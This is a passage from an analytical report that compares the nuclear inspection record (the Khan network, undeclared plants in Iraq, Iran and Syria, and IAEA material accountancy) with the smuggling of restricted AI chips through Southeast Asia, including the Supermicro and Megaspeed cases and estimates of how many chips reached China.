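The Malaysian police concluded that Scomi's managers had not known what they were making. The inquiry was awkward because Prime Minister Abdullah Badawi had ordered it, and his son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, was a major shareholder in Scomi. The police also argued that the aluminium was not a controlled material and gave no cause for suspicion. But Albright's institute published a June 2002 invoice, addressed to Urs Tinner at Scomi, that included tubes on the international control lists.

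The invoice weakens the police's argument more than their conclusion. Tinner ordered the tubes, and a different Malaysian firm made them into rotors. His habit of removing drawings suggests he was hiding the parts' purpose from the staff, though it would also have destroyed evidence against them. The workers probably did not know, and nothing published proves that the managers did. But the managers accepted a large one-off order for precision parts without asking what it was for.

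The case that the government did not know is much weaker for Pakistan. President Pervez Musharraf said that the nuclear scientists had worked with complete autonomy and that his government had no part in the sales. The United States repeatedly said that it had no evidence of government involvement, but Pakistan never allowed outsiders to question Khan, as Paul Kerr notes in *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*. Tahir said that uranium gas and centrifuges had left Pakistan for Libya by air. Khan probably needed help from at least some officials to move such cargo. Lawler has alleged that Pakistani generals were on Khan's payroll, according to ETV Bharat (2025). If so, the generals were corrupt accomplices, but this would not prove that the government had ordered the sales.

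### Punishments and new rules

Tenet had confronted Musharraf in a New York hotel on 25 September 2003, shortly before the seizure, with copies of blueprints that should have been in a Pakistani vault. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent years under house arrest but never stood trial.

Others in the network also received little punishment. The Malaysian police chief said Tahir had broken no Malaysian law and was free to leave, according to Fox News' *Confessed Nuclear Black Marketeer Freed*. Malaysia later detained him without trial and had released him by June 2008, when an official would not say whether investigators had found him innocent (Taipei Times, 2008). In South Africa, the case against Geiges, Wisser and the company Krisch Engineering led to a plea and sentence agreement in September 2007. A Swiss court convicted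 the three Tinners in 2012, but none went back to prison because of time already spent in custody.

Weak laws were part of the problem. The Malaysian police pointed out that the country's atomic energy law did not cover the seized parts. Malaysia had also not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires states to report exports of some nuclear equipment, though the police argued that the protocol would not have covered these parts anyway.

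In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the weapons treaties, to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, secure related materials, and enforce export controls. This closed the legal gap on paper, but governments still had to pass the laws, and Malaysia did not adopt a comprehensive export control act until 2010. Even then, a law would not have helped officials who could not tell a centrifuge part from an oil fitting, unless it also required exporters to find out who the real customer was.

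In May 2003, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement with ten other countries. Its members agree to use their existing legal powers to stop suspect cargoes, and they hold joint exercises. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser at the time of the seizure, credited the initiative with stopping the *BBC China*. Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. I think Tobey is right that intelligence would almost certainly have led to the seizure without the initiative, but that German and Italian membership made it easier to arrange.

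Salisbury wrote in 2023 that no network comparable to Khan's had appeared in the previous twenty years. Iran and North Korea had instead bought much of what they needed on the international market themselves, using the methods Khan had used for Pakistan.

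## Undeclared nuclear plants in Iraq, Iran and Syria

Iraq, Iran and Syria built secret nuclear plants, although they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Libya had made the same commitments, but it never assembled the plant it had bought. In the other three countries, the first lead came from a defector, an exile group or an intelligence service, and IAEA inspectors followed it up. The start dates below are approximate.

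| Plant | Work began | First suspected | Proved | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants | 1982 | Late 1980s, from Iraqi purchases, though nobody had identified the main method | July 1991 | A defector, then inspectors who photographed the equipment | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | February 2003 | An exile group named the site | Negotiations, then UN sanctions from 2006 |
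| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Several years before 2009, by American officials' account | October 2009 | Western intelligence; Iran disclosed it days before they announced it | More UN sanctions in 2010 |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 as a reactor | "Very likely" in 2011, confirmed in 2026 | Photographs from inside the building | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |

### How material accountancy works, and what it misses

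To find out whether anything is missing from a declared plant, inspectors work out one sum for each period, using the closing stock as they measure it:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 320 kg left. The inspectors weigh and sample the stock and find 311 kg, so 9 kg is missing. That is more than the 8 kg the IAEA counts as roughly what a state needs for a first bomb.

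How alarming the 9 kg gap is depends on the measurement error. If the typical error in the whole calculation is 3 kg, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a gap this large about once in 700 years. If the plant were ten times bigger and the error grew in proportion, to 30 kg, a 9 kg gap would be well within that error.

Now suppose the same government mines its own uranium and enriches it at a second site, which it has not reported. The inspectors find all 320 kg at the declared plant, so the sum is 300 + 200 − 180 − 320 = 0, and they correctly report that nothing is missing. More accurate scales would not help, because the second site's uranium never entered the accounts.

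Accountancy works well for its intended purpose. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, estimates that on 13 June 2025 the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the estimate for the other 8 kg presumably relies on the plants' operating records. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the chain-reacting isotope. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

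### Iraq's secret programme beside the inspected reactors

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. By 1982 Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment. Their main method used large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, which separated the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it, partly because it consumed so much electricity. Much of the design had long been public. Intelligence services were looking for purchases of centrifuge parts and did not expect anyone to revive the old method.

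IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for all the reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were developing the magnets in other buildings of the same complex, which the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. The main production plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had no security fence of its own because it was inside a military zone, and its power came through underground cables. The uranium came from Iraq's own phosphate deposits, and the rules of the time did not require Iraq to account fully for uranium at such an early stage of processing.

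After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare and surrender its nuclear weapons work. Its first declaration left out the magnets. A defector described them to American officials, and satellite images showed where Iraq was moving the equipment. On 28 June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away from a military camp near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July.

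Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. "Nearly" describes Iraq's crash project to build one bomb better than its work with enrichment magnets, which by January 1991 had produced only small amounts of weakly enriched uranium. Iraq started the crash project after invading Kuwait in August 1990, planning to take highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors and make the bomb before the inspectors could react. Allied bombing interrupted the work, and the outside world learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The inspectors' fuel accounting would have revealed the theft, but perhaps not until their next visit, months later.

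### The reforms after Iraq

The IAEA had always had the right to request a special inspection at a place a state had not declared, but it first did so in 1993, in North Korea, after samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused. This power was plainly not enough, because the agency could use it only by publicly accusing a government. Over the 1990s, the agency and its members added several others.

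One method of detection was environmental sampling. Processing uranium releases particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which stick to walls, floors and clothing for years. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles to show whether uranium was present and how far it had been enriched. Cleaning a building rarely removes every particle.

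The agency also began to collect information from sources other than the inspected state. Its analysts study commercial satellite images, scientific papers and trade records, and governments pass on tips from their intelligence services, though they choose what to share.

A third reform changed when states report new plants. Under the old rule, a state normally had to report a plant no later than 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build the whole plant in secret. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

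The largest change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose whether to join. An ordinary safeguards agreement mostly covers places that hold nuclear material. Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site and its workshops for making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice to check a declaration or follow up a question, or on two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already visiting. They can take samples there, and they do not have to accuse anyone first. Baker thinks inspectors could adapt nuclear methods of this kind to AI chips.

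With these rules in force, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings around its reactors at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to take swipe samples from their walls. Tarmiya would still have been difficult to detect, because inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about one industrial site in a military zone. The defector who supplied that reason came forward only after the war.

### Natanz and Fordow

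In about 2000, Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz, in the centre of the country. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named the site at a press conference in Washington. The source of the group's information is still disputed, and may have been an intelligence service. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they saw about 160 assembled centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls large enough for some 50,000. The centrifuge design had come from the Khan network.

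Building Natanz in secret was probably legal, because Iran had not yet accepted the new rule on early notice and the plant had received no nuclear material. But Iran did break its obligations by failing to report uranium it imported from China in 1991 and by testing centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there for months and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples they took in August 2003 still contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

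Iran had admitted to only very low levels of enrichment, and claimed that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA needed samples from the supplier to check this. Kerr reported in 2005 that inspectors had taken samples at several places in Pakistan, and that Pakistan had agreed in principle to send centrifuges for testing. By then the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation of the particles. Sampling had exposed a false declaration, but finding out where the particles came from took about two years and the help of Pakistan, which had its own reasons to be discreet.

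Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006. In March 2007 it announced that it would return to the old 180-day rule, which the IAEA said it could not do on its own. Around this time it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. American officials later said they had watched the site for several years. Iran, having probably found out that the American, British and French governments knew about the plant, told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009. The three countries' leaders revealed it publicly four days later.

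Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb in about a year. Iran said it wanted a protected plant in case someone attacked Natanz. That could be true, but it does not explain the secrecy, since a plant under a mountain would be about as hard to bomb if the IAEA knew where it was.

### The reactor at Al Kibar

American intelligence officials concluded that North Korea and Syria had been cooperating on nuclear matters "probably as early as 1997", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. They based this on information collected from 2001, when Syria probably started building at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. They had suspected the partnership for about six years before they received evidence, in the spring of 2007, that its main product, the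 building at Al Kibar, was a reactor.

The disguise explains part of the delay. The reactor was modelled on the one at Yongbyon, which produces North Korea's plutonium, and anyone who knew that design might have recognised its outline from above. The builders therefore added curtain walls and a false roof to make it look like an ordinary square building. Satellite images also showed none of the power lines an analyst would expect at a nuclear power station, because the reactor was not meant to generate electricity. Photographs taken inside the building finally revealed the reactor.

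Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The United States kept its evidence secret for seven months. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had not wanted to provoke Syria into retaliating. Syria used the time to clear the ruins and put up a new building on the site. The IAEA's governing board first heard the allegation that the destroyed building was a reactor on 2 June 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

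Syria let inspectors visit once, later that month. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*). The IAEA (2010) also listed Syrian purchases of pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite. Graphite slows neutrons in a reactor of this type, and builders add barite to concrete to block radiation. Syria said the purchases were civilian, but its account of the barite did not fit the agency's other information.

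Each item had an innocent explanation, as the fermenters at the Soviet institutes did. The agency considered the items together and concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month, the agency's board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency could also have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea, but never did.

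The case then made little progress for thirteen years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that in 2024 Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors sample three places connected with the reactor, and that samples from one contained uranium particles. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised full access, and on 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about nuclear material it had found at a site near Damascus.

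The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, went there in August and later said that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). A reactor like Yongbyon's holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria had made a complete load and hidden it for nearly nineteen years.

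Accountancy could not have revealed any of this uranium, and foreign intelligence did not do much better. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been closely monitoring Site 99, a store of material from the reactor project, for two years. Yet in the week before Grossi's visit, American officials were describing the Syrian material as uranium oxide, an early product of refining, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Nobody could tell whether the material was refined ore or finished reactor fuel without going in.

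Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The IAEA also linked one of the related locations to plans for reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). In 2008 American analysts had expressed low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they could not find a reprocessing plant. Grossi said that the reactor was very efficient at producing weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged". On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board declared that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

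### How well the reformed system has worked

Baker finds no known major failure where a state had both an ordinary safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants. This is encouraging, but states choose whether to accept the protocol. A government planning a secret plant has good reason to decline it, as Syria did, or to leave it, as Iran has done twice. The good record may therefore owe as much to the kind of state that signs as to the inspections. It also leaves out any failures that remain undiscovered.

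Iran is the best test of the protocol because it applied it for part of the time that it had something to hide. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors who sampled it the next year found uranium particles. In 2020 the agency used the protocol to request access to two more undeclared sites. Iran refused for months before allowing access, and the inspectors found uranium particles at both. Most of the suspected activities dated from before 2004, so the samples revealed work more than fifteen years old.

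Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops where it makes centrifuge parts, and the IAEA no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has. The agency says that until Iran applies the protocol again, it cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared activities. The agency still counted Iran's declared uranium accurately until June 2025.

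More than 140 states have the protocol in force. Others, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, do not, and are not breaking any rule by staying out.

### Access in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

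Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation. In September 2025 it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but it cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution demanding information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr, at the start of June and in mid-September.

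The agency does not know what happened to the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, because it has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that inspectors maintain with cameras, seals and regular visits. It also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, whether Iran is making more, or where the Isfahan plant is. The plant counts as a declared facility, but inspectors have never seen it and do not know whether it contains nuclear material.

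In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium, but the images did not show what the vehicles carried. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the missing plant inside the same complex. It also identifies another set of tunnels where work has taken place, known as Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. These inferences are reasonable, and the IAEA could check them in a few days if Iran let it in.

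Inspectors have not yet gained access to the sites through diplomacy. In June 2026, Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In October, Grossi asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

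Iran replied in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out if it is hiding the uranium, but its complaint is not only a pretext. The three enrichment plants it was known to be running in June 2025 were all declared and under inspection, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of them. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site makes it a target.

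At the IAEA board's quarterly meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). IAEA inspectors say they are ready to return at short notice. Iran's safeguards agreement is still legally in force.

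## Restricted AI chips diverted through Southeast Asia

Smugglers have been evading American export controls on advanced AI chips on a large scale since at least 2024. They are breaking American law, and sometimes local laws against false declarations. But no treaty bans the trade or requires Malaysia and Singapore, which many of the chips pass through, to block it. Dealers in China can sell the chips legally.

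### From the server maker to the buyer

The most detailed public account of the route is an American indictment that a Manhattan court unsealed in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises it. The case concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

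According to the prosecutors, the orders began with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang got executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

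A. Q. Khan's traders relabelled centrifuge parts in Dubai in much the same way, but a Chinese buyer receives a finished machine and needs only a data centre to put it in.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors do not claim that all of them went to China, but they say that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants did, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

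Other cases are much smaller. U.S. prosecutors charged four people living in the United States in a case involving about 400 older chips (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). In March 2026 they charged three more people over a plan to buy chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*).

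### Dummy servers and moved serial numbers

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which follows the text of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for the servers it was buying.

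The defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Supermicro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025. In December the Commerce Department planned its own check, and the defendants evidently knew it was coming. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching these to the dummies and their boxes, and packing everything up again.

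An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers with the sales records could have found nothing wrong. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the trick, as would a reliable way to check where the chips themselves were.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One was obstruction of justice, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive.

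Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in a statement quoted by CFO Dive that the alleged conduct was "a contravention of the company's policies and compliance controls". Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the individuals had deceived the company. Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, is a harder case than a front company that only forwards chips and has to invent a use for them. Megaspeed runs data centres, and a cloud company that does so can show inspectors thousands of chips at work.

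Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026), Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a machine-written digest of other reports, says that American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

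Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that it did so because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors examine some of the boxes in its data centres (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when reports of an affair with Alice Huang led Jensen Huang to resign. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. American officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the claim "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy.

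On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List. Sending them goods covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

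Two weeks later, on 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. They accused the defendants of diverting servers to China, "Including on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", in the words of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment and used his own companies to hide the real buyers, including a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

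Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not be a customer because it would not pass the company's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If this is true, the hold kept Megaspeed from buying under its own name, and the conspirators evaded it by putting another company's name on the order.

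Shao is believed to be in China. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of a crime. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says Huang left in August 2025, and describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". It has also announced an audit of its restricted chips and an internal inquiry.

### Looking for missing chips

Nuclear inspectors look for a gap between what a plant received and what they can count there, and journalists have done the same sum for Megaspeed. A Bloomberg investigation, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. With no opening stock and no recorded shipments out:

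0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors unaccounted for

That is 37% of everything the company imported. Measurement error can sometimes explain a gap in plutonium accounts, but it cannot explain this one because processors come in whole numbers. The gap could still have innocent causes. Some processors may have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and the imports and the catalogue may not cover the same dates. Megaspeed could settle the matter by producing the missing processors, and its audit ought to do that.

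The sum also leaves out anything Megaspeed bought under another name. If the Japanese company did order 1,000 servers for it, with the usual eight processors in each, those 8,000 processors would be missing from both sides of the balance, just as uranium at an undeclared plant is missing from a country's declared stocks.

Investigators could also compare two countries' trade statistics. Suppose, for illustration, that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia in a year, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of servers exported to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

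A gap like that would be weaker evidence than the Megaspeed count. Not every server contains restricted chips, and customs offices follow different rules. China generally records the country where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong counts as Malaysian on arrival, though Malaysia would have recorded an export to Hong Kong. Statisticians find gaps like this in ordinary trade. Smuggling would also produce a gap in this direction, because an importer in China has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia has needed a permit for American AI chips since July 2025.

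Researchers who trace individual shipments have found far less than the prosecutors allege. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of what Company-1 spent on servers. C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents, so it thinks its total is almost certainly too low.

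### Servers traced from Shanghai to Malaysia

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that followed the H100, had been installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said three days after the report that it had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)).

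This is the strongest public evidence that particular chips made the journey, because two parties with different interests confirmed where it began and ended, but it does not establish who moved them. Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed had ever been one. It said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the equipment got there. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it said it would stop supplying this customer if the customer had broken the agreement. By then Gigabyte had already sent the customer a few more shipments.

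The week before, Reuters had found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise finance. Much of the equipment was at the same data centre.

Borrowers describe their equipment to lenders because they want the loan, and owning these servers is not an offence in China. A government hiding chips from an international inspectorate would be much more careful with its records and would probably keep them secret. Serial numbers help trace chips only after someone has found them.

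### Enforcement in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

American officials have depended on other governments to enforce a rule those governments did not make and have a good deal to lose by enforcing. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centres made up 43.9% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. The share was 0.4% in 2021.

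In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune (2025)). Malaysia introduced its export permits that July, but it still requires no licence to import the chips. On 15 October 2026 customs officers found 30 servers, worth over $12 million, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, in transit between two Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total seized in linked cases at $25 million, about a hundredth of what Company-1 is said to have bought.

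Malaysia was slower to act on Megaspeed. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had formally requested an investigation. Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether any chips had left the country and that it had not cleared the company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no sign that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia.

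Singapore, which was investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025, complained that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans. Washington had suspected Megaspeed for two years, but the other host government said that nobody had asked it for help. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both the American and the Singaporean inquiries were still open in late November.

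In early 2025, however, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would go. In November 2026 it charged a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Fraud is a practical charge for a country that does not enforce American export rules, because prosecutors need to prove only that the buyer lied to the seller.

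Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including staff of Nvidia and Supermicro. According to PBS, the prosecutors' papers mention a rule that company staff must visit any client who buys more than eight high-end AI servers. Eight servers usually hold 64 chips. A buyer could avoid a visit by splitting a large order among several companies.

### Nvidia's account

Jensen Huang's position on smuggling changed during 2026. Nvidia had earlier said it had no evidence of diversion to China. At the Senate hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, and he replied that his earlier statements were not lies.

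His written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more guarded. He says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not think Megaspeed was doing so. Nvidia is still investigating. It has created two senior posts for compliance and intelligence and introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. He also writes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

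Huang's statement about belief is hard to disprove, and it is consistent with cutting off a customer on suspicion alone. What Nvidia had been told matters more. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show when officials first warned it about Megaspeed. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

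### How many chips reached China

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be most of it. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent, usually legally.

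Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain abroad and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI modeled each step and combined the results.

| | Diversion model | Resale model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips | Number of dealers in China, multiplied by the chips each sells in a year |
| Adjusts for | False allegations, chips that never arrived, and smuggling nobody detected | Chips that reach users without going through dealers |
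| Median | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% interval | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of these come from two cases, Supermicro with about 141,000 and Megaspeed with about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is the 50,000 missing processors, most of them Blackwells, converted into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers that figure very uncertain and says it is possible that none of those chips was diverted.

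The model then has to guess how much smuggling never came to light. In simplified form:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

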